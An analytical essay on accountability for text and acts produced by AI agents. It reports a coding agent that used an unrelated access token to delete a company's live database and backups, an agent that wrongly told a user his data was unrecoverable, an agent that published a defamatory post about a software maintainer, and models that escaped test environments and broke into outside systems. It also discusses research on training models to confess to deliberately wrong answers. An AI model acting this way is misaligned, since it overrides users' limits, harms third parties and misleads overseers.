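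The letter's statement that xAI was reviewing the matter is more serious, because it is a factual claim about a company. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI had made no comment for days. Techdirt quotes a later count by WIRED of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or undressed that Grok published in under five minutes. Somebody at xAI may have been reviewing the problem, but the letter is not evidence of it, because apologies usually promise improvement and the model was likely to include such a promise whether or not it was true.

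xAI did apologise for Grok in July 2025, after the chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes that statement to the team behind Grok, which blamed an update containing "deprecated code" that had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by users. The company added that it had modified the system, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). A company's explanation of its own failure may be self-serving, but it is evidence of what the company was prepared to tell the public. Even if Grok had drafted the July statement, it would still have been xAI's apology, because xAI chose to issue it.

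The July statement also appeared on Grok's account, so readers can't tell from the account name whether a statement came from the company or was requested by a user. They have to check whether a user's prompt appears above the post and whether the company confirms the statement elsewhere. The Hamburg court that held xAI responsible for Grok's posts might well hold it responsible for the January letter too, even if no one at the company had read it.

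### An agent that "confessed" to deleting a database

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions, can produce a confession to something it has done. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when a login problem blocked it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that also held the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

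Crane says that he then asked the agent why it had deleted the data, but he does not give the exact wording of his prompt. The output opened with a rule against guessing, in capitals and with a swear word, then listed the other rules the agent had broken. The swearing, which many readers found striking, was Crane's own. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a software company's account of an interview with him, reports that the rule was in his project file. Given a list of rules, a record of the deletion and a question from someone who had just lost his data, the model was likely to produce a confession that matched the rules to the breaches.

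Parts of this confession are easy to check. The project file shows what the rules were, and the session log would show whether anyone had asked the agent to delete anything. It is much harder to check the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The claim has some support if the log shows that the agent wrote out this assumption before it ran the command. Otherwise, it may only be a plausible explanation that another model could write from the same log.

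ServiceNow also asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session or a new one. In the original session, the model can use the stored record of its earlier steps, whereas in a new one it has only what the user supplies. It is less clear whether a model can report on internal processing it never wrote down. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued about this in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One cited experiments by Anthropic as proof that models have some access to their internal states. Another quoted Anthropic's summary that "most of the time models fail to demonstrate introspection". Both can be right, but if introspection usually fails, it is little use to someone who can't tell when it has worked.

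An apologetic output can also be wrong about simple facts. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error of judgement" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of the damage on a 100-point scale. It also told him that he could not recover the data, but Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that restores databases, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports.

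Developers can train models to report on themselves more accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that writes a separate report after its main answer. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting misconduct doesn't reduce the model's reward for the main answer. In one example, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, a model deliberately answered five questions incorrectly and identified all five in its report. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) puts the rate of correct confessions in hacking scenarios at 89.7 percent. Across all the categories OpenAI tested, unreported failures fell to an average of 4.4 percent.

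OpenAI's figures are good evidence about trained confessions because the researchers could compare the confessions with what the model had done. The figures don't measure how accurate a confession is when an angry user demands one in an ordinary chat. A model can also correctly report which of its answers were wrong but be wrong about why it gave them.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents were soon discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and posting manifestos against humanity. Each agent had an owner, who wrote a file setting its personality and could tell it to post at any time. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Still,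 many people took the posts as a sign of what AI systems think when nobody is directing them. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026).

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the owners' influence from the agents' own activity by looking at when they posted. The software behind most agents woke them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

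CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17 and 1 hours have the same average but give about 1.6. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the other 29.9 percent fell in between.

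These are shares of accounts, not of posts. The autonomous accounts posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones, so their share of posts may be larger than their share of accounts. Li also had to leave out the 82 percent of accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

Nobody had a list of posts that owners had told their agents to write, so Li tested the method using a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This fits the idea that people were actively managing the irregular accounts and noticed at once when the site came back.

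Li's conclusion that humans staged the most famous posts has weaker support. Li traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But timing could classify the first poster for only four of them. If 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, the chance that four accounts picked at random include none is

(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 51 percent

Li also argues that the themes depended on human effort, citing their decline after the shutdown as evidence. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of the total. But posts about "my human" also fell sharply, and Li attributes those posts to topics the site itself suggested to agents. A decline after the shutdown can therefore have other causes, including loss of novelty.

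Timing also has a more basic limit as evidence. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that for any post an agent makes unprompted, an owner could have written a private instruction that would produce the same text at the same time. An agent that posts every four hours may still be following a detailed brief to complain about humans. A very fast reaction to an unexpected event is some evidence that no person was involved, but a slow one isn't evidence either way. Li's figures are a good reason not to treat Moltbook posts as spontaneous, but they can't show who supplied the opinion in any one post, which would require seeing the owner's file and messages to the agent.

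### Tests that separate the user from the model

Suppose a log shows a chatbot stating, late in a long conversation, that it believes its maker is hiding safety problems. The user has spent an hour hinting at this. An investigator with access to the same version of the model can run several tests:

- **Use a neutral prompt.** Ask in a new chat how open the company is about safety, without suggesting an answer.
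- **Ask for the opposite.** If the model writes an equally heartfelt defence of the company on request, the original statement may owe its position to the prompt.
- **Resample.** Run the same prompt many times, since a statement that appears in 2 of 100 outputs is weak evidence of any tendency.
- **Vary the user's opinion.** Keep the question the same but have the user express suspicion in one version and trust in another.
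- **Compare words with behaviour.** Give the model a task in which the supposed belief should make a difference, such as choosing whether to rely on the company's safety report.
- **Examine internal activity.** See how the user's opinion changes the processing that leads to the answer.

Here are some invented results for two models, showing how many of 100 outputs accuse the company:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
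|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 80 | 15 |
| User expresses suspicion | 88 | 92 |
| User expresses trust | 74 | 3 |

Changing the user's opinion moves model A by 14 points and model B by 89. The user is responsible for most of model B's accusation. Model A makes the accusation under all three prompts, so its training or the standing instructions must be the main source. The accusation could still be false, because a model trained on thousands of articles accusing technology companies of secrecy may repeat it without any information about this company.

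To test a model for sycophancy, the user's opinion has to change without any new evidence. If the user uploads a leaked memo, a model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that one earlier method separates sycophancy from such justified changes, and that no single measure of agreement captures sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each of the user's claims is valid, so that agreeing with a correct claim does not count against the model.

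When a model has been assigned a character, its answers need to be compared with those it gives without one. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests 13 models on 4,950 prompts, first as a plain assistant and then in each of 275 personas. The difference between the two conditions shows what the persona adds. An investigator who can get hold of a deployer's standing instructions, or the file of a Moltbook agent's owner, can test the model with and without them in the same way.

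Researchers have begun to observe the user's influence inside models. A model processes a prompt through a stack of layers before it produces each word. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares this processing when the user does and doesn't state an opinion. Several layers before the model retrieves an answer, the opinion has already reached the point where that answer will form, and it biases what the model retrieves. This is more direct evidence than a difference between outputs, but the mechanism varied with how the user expressed the opinion. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial chatbots.

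### Is there a stable believer?

Some critics think these tests look for something that isn't there. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that Grok cannot apologise or blame anyone because it only predicts likely words. Whether or not models can assert anything, knowing that a system predicts words doesn't tell us how consistent its predictions are. Nor do the two Grok letters, since a speechwriter could write both on request and still hold a firm opinion about the images.

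The opposing view is that training gives a model dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways across many situations, and that evidence can reveal them. Sycophancy is one such disposition. The critics are right that models often go along with the user, but this tendency can be measured in each model, and it differed widely between the seven families. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour more typical of their training data, which suggests that a role does not completely replace the dispositions a model acquired in training.

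An agent's consistency alone doesn't show that it comes from training. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook's agents had "strong individual inertia" and barely adapted to one another. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier correctly identified a text's author 89.6 percent of the time for agents and 45.8 percent of the time for Reddit users. Both results could come from the fixed files that owners wrote. Testing this would require running the same model with different files and seeing what stays the same.

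The dispositional view is more useful to an investigator because tests can refute its claims. But it does not justify speaking of a model's beliefs as freely as a person's. We expect someone who sincerely believes a rule is important to cite it, follow it and notice when they have broken it. Crane's agent cited his rules fluently after breaking them, so its answers about the rules were a poor guide to how it would behave. An investigator would learn much more about its behavior by running it on a hundred similar tasks with a dummy database than by asking it whether it understood.

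The shop owner could also test the model instead of relying on the chatbot's apology. If the owner ran the original one-line request 1,000 times and 12 of the drafts mentioned a defective part, that would show the model sometimes invents this detail on its own. If none did, the apology would still be no stronger as evidence than before, and the owner would have to use the chat log.

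## Text and acts of AI agents that no one specifically requested

In every version of the apology letter so far, the owner asked for a letter and then sent it. With an AI agent, the owner doesn't need to do either. Suppose the owner connects an agent to the shop's email and tells it to "settle the complaint". The agent may look up the order, write to the customer, offer a refund, accept a courier's online terms to arrange the return, and report that the matter is closed. The customer could read "we knew the part was defective when we shipped it" before anyone at the shop knows the message exists. People usually adopt a model's words by reading and sending them, but no one at the shop has read or sent this message.

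People who act for themselves carry out their own intentions. With an AI system, Ram and colleagues point out, the user has the aim and the system acts on it. They also describe details on which the user has no preference yet but would form one if shown some options. Whether to admit fault may be such a detail for the owner. Someone who reads a chatbot's draft gets a chance to decide, but if an agent sends the message itself, the owner may never have formed a preference about the admission, in which case there is none for an investigator to discover.

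### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on the free software OpenClaw. The project accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved, and it had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past work and personal information and published a long blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. The post presented invented details as fact and attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple".

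OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's operator later published its file, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, push back against bullying, champion free speech and not "be an asshole". It contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh thinks it is easy to see how such lines led to the post. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one incident which lines mattered.

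Some of the instructions may not have come from a person either. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed the lines about championing free speech and not standing down. The operator suspected that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, which would make the instructions co-written text too.

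The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, the operator had told the agent to schedule its own checks for projects to work on, and otherwise sent it short messages such as "Respond how you want". The operator denied asking for the post or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent only to "act more professional" after it reported negative feedback. The operator apologised to Shambaugh but had let the agent run for six more days after the post appeared.

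Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had reconstructed the account's public activity. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. But, as with the posts on Moltbook, regular timing can't rule out a private instruction to retaliate. The operator's messages and the earlier versions of SOUL.md would be much more informative. Shambaugh believes the operator's story, but it is very hard to check because, as Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports, the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server.

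In his second post, Shambaugh argued that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, since either way harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. He is right about the next victim, but the answer affects how much to blame the operator. An operator who ordered the attack intended it, whereas one who left the agent unsupervised with instructions to push back was careless. The six days matter in either case, because an operator who learns what an agent has published and lets it carry on can no longer claim to have been unaware of the risk.

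Shambaugh wrote that "in theory, whoever deployed any given agent is responsible for its actions", but he had no way to find out who that was. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh contrasts this with Ars Technica's coverage of the story, which used quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. The publication withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility, so readers knew whom to be angry with. Shambaugh wants rules that would identify agents, trace them to their owners and make those owners liable, and he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them.

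The agent's account later posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible, on the grounds that a boss can discipline an employee but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding an instruction. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight as evidence. The argument also fails, because an operator can switch the agent off, as this one eventually did.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

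American contract law has had rules for unread machine messages since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and a program and a person can form one too. If the shop's agent offers the customer $400 and the customer accepts, the shop probably owes $400. If the agent clicks "I agree" on the courier's website, the courier's terms probably bind the shop as well.

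The drafters wrote in their official comments that a program is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 14 leaves the terms of an automated deal and their effect to ordinary contract law, so not every such deal is binding. The shop could still argue mistake if its agent had offered $40,000 for a $30 part. Courts are more willing to release a party from a mistaken contract if the other side knew about the mistake, but this is hard to apply when the other side was also a program.

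Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off Quoine's pricing program from outside market data, and B2C2's trading program sold ether to other users for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. For its defence, Quoine had to prove that B2C2 had known the buyers were mistaken, but nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades.

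The majority looked instead at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for moments when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he did this to manage risk, not to exploit other people's errors, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

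The majority's approach made sense for a program that did only what its programmer had told it to, at a price he had typed himself. It works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the $40,000. A court could look at the users' instructions instead. If the customer had told their own agent to "keep asking, their bot sometimes makes crazy offers", that would show what the customer knew. But if the customer typed only "sort this out", a court applying the majority's test would find no knowledge of a mistake and would probably uphold the deal. Under Mance's test, the court could undo it, which seems the better result when no person on either side chose the figure.

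These rules can bind the shop to a promise that nobody there read. They do not make the agent's factual claims true, and the shop may owe a refund without having known of a defect.

### "A tool, not a person"

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court considered who is acting when an AI agent does something. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Amazon argued that the servers were not passive because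 they directed each step. Perplexity answered that any intent to enter protected pages, such as the checkout, was the user's.

In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an appeals court held that the user of Perplexity's AI assistant was the one who had accessed Amazon's site, because the assistant was "a tool, not a person" and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. One of the judges had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", as Stockopedia reports, but the court did not need to decide that question. The court lifted an injunction against Perplexity, and in September it left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

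The decision resembles the UETA comments in treating the agent as its user's tool. But it interprets one word, "access", in a criminal statute that courts read narrowly, and the judges left open whether Perplexity is liable in tort. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the ruling narrow but important. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, a law professor, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. Past some point, still undefined, the provider would become the legal actor. Comet's users also face some risk, because the court noted that Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service.

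If an agent is treated as a tool, a law that requires intent is hard to apply when no person intended the act. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes two such incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests. In some of Anthropic's tests, the prompt described everything around the models as simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. Most commentators thought that neither company had broken the hacking law, partly because nobody had decided to break in. A victim suing for negligence would have to prove that the companies had taken too little care in setting up the tests, but not that anyone had decided to break in.

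### Whether the agent's message is an admission

If the customer sues and offers the agent's email to prove that the shop knew about the defect, the obvious grounds for admitting it are Rule 801's paragraphs on authorised speakers (C) and on agents and employees (D). The customer can argue that the shop gave the program the job of answering complaints, and the program wrote the email about a complaint. An employee's email would be admissible under (D), and a business should not be able to avoid that by replacing its complaints staff with software.

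The shop can reply that a program is neither a person nor a common-law agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law from 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user that cannot be an agent. The reasons for admitting employees' statements also apply poorly to a program. Employees usually know something about their own work and have good reason not to harm their employer with a false confession. A model with access only to the order record has no information about what happened in the warehouse, and it has no job at risk if its statement is false. The shop should win this argument on the current wording.

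Winning it may not help the shop much, though. If the program is the shop's instrument, the customer can argue that the email is the shop's own statement under paragraph (A), as an automatic reply would be. The shop would answer that a person approves the wording of an automatic reply in advance, whereas nobody intended this assertion. The shop would then have to argue, as with the unread letter, that the email is irrelevant, and whether it is depends on what the agent consulted. If the agent opened an inspection note before writing, the customer's lawyer should ask for the note, which an employee wrote and which would be much better evidence. If it opened only the order record, the email proves almost nothing about what the shop knew.

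The instruction to "settle" may protect the shop more than any of these arguments. Rule 408 generally prevents a party from using statements made in compromise negotiations to prove a disputed claim. If the customer had already demanded compensation and the shop had refused, the agent was negotiating a compromise, and the judge should probably exclude the admission. If the customer had only complained that the part was late, there may have been no disputed claim yet, in which case the rule would not apply.

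### Who should answer for the message

Suppose the agent's sentence is false and the part was sound. The customer posts the email online, and the part's manufacturer loses orders and wants someone to compensate it. The owner had typed only "settle the complaint" and had switched off the setting that required approval for each message.

If deployers were strictly responsible for their agents, the shop would pay and the manufacturer would not have to investigate how the agent worked. Moffatt's claim over Air Canada's chatbot had a similar result, though the tribunal there relied on a lack of reasonable care. Strict responsibility gives deployers a reason to compare the cost of checking with the cost of mistakes. Take a large retailer whose agent closes 10,000 complaints a year, with one false admission in every 2,000 that costs $8,000 on average. The expected loss is

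10,000 × (1 / 2,000) × $8,000 = $40,000 a year

If a person costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes to read each message, reading them all costs about $10,000. A retailer that must bear the loss will pay for the reading. These figures are invented, and if errors were rarer, paying for the harm could be cheaper. Making the deployer bear the loss is harsh on a small shop that took every precaution its software offered, and it is useless when nobody can identify the deployer, as Shambaugh found.

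Responsibility could instead follow control. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to ask who ultimately controls what an agent does and which sites it interacts with. The owner controlled the approval setting, so the shop would pay here. If the provider had offered no such setting and had hidden an instruction to accept fault whenever that would close a complaint, the provider would bear most of the responsibility. This approach is fairer to careful deployers, but the manufacturer would have to learn about settings and instructions that the shop and the provider may prefer to keep private. It would also give providers a reason to add approval settings that they know busy users will switch off.

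Another proposal would make the provider liable for output that the deployer could not have foreseen, since only the provider can study how the model behaves for all its customers. The result would depend on how broadly a court described the output. Nobody could have foreseen this exact sentence about this part, so a court that described the output that narrowly would make the provider pay for nearly every invention. If the court instead described it as a model making something up, the provider would pay for almost none, because anyone who follows the news knows that models sometimes do this. Under that broad description, the provider would also pay less as its model's faults became better known. It would be better to ask whether this type of error was unusually common in the product and whether the provider had warned about it.

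Some proposals rely on records that link each of an agent's acts to an instruction. In the matplotlib case, such a record might have shown whether anyone ordered the attack. In the complaint example, it would link the email to the instruction "settle the complaint", which is accurate but uninformative, because everything the agent did that day has the same link. The record would be more useful if it also listed the files the agent opened before it wrote the sentence.

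Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, doubt that better records can restore accountability. They propose a workshop on what happens when agents merge, rewrite and draft a team's work. They distinguish a record of how something came about from what they call witnessed contribution, which happens in front of other people who can recognise it as someone's judgment and challenge it. In one planned exercise, groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with an agent. The groups then have to work out who had the central idea, whose view prevailed in a disagreement and who should answer if the main claim is wrong. The organisers predict that the log will not be enough to answer these questions.

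That prediction is untested, and the organisers would write the test materials themselves. A full log often shows who first typed an idea, as it could have in the Krafton case. But the organisers are right that no log can show whether someone could have defended a claim that nobody questioned. Their own acknowledgements illustrate the difficulty. The organisers assert full authorship there and report using Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure", but they warn in the same paper that an agent's tidying can restructure an argument and shift the credit for its ideas.

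In the shop, a witnessed contribution would mean that someone saw the admission before the agent sent it and could ask how the shop knew. Requiring this for every message would remove most of the reason for using an agent, so the shop could require it only for messages that admit fault, accuse someone or promise more than a set amount.

The proposals disagree most when the owner had less choice:

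| Proposal | Owner typed "settle the complaint" and switched approval off | Provider offered no approval setting and hid an instruction to admit fault | Owner typed "say whatever it takes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility of the deployer | Shop pays | Shop pays | Shop pays |
| Responsibility according to control | Shop pays | Provider pays most | Shop pays |
| Provider liability for unforeseeable output | Depends on how broadly the court describes the error | Provider pays | Shop pays |
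| Records linking acts to instructions | Link to a broad goal, which settles little | Points to the provider, if the record includes its instructions | Points to the owner |

In the middle column, strict responsibility makes the shop pay for something it could neither see nor prevent. One solution would be to let the manufacturer recover from the shop, which it can identify, and let the shop recover from the provider to the extent that the provider controlled the software. The manufacturer would not have to investigate the software, and the provider would still have a reason to fix it. But this works only if the shop can recover from the provider in practice, and software contracts often cap what a provider owes at roughly the fees the customer has paid.
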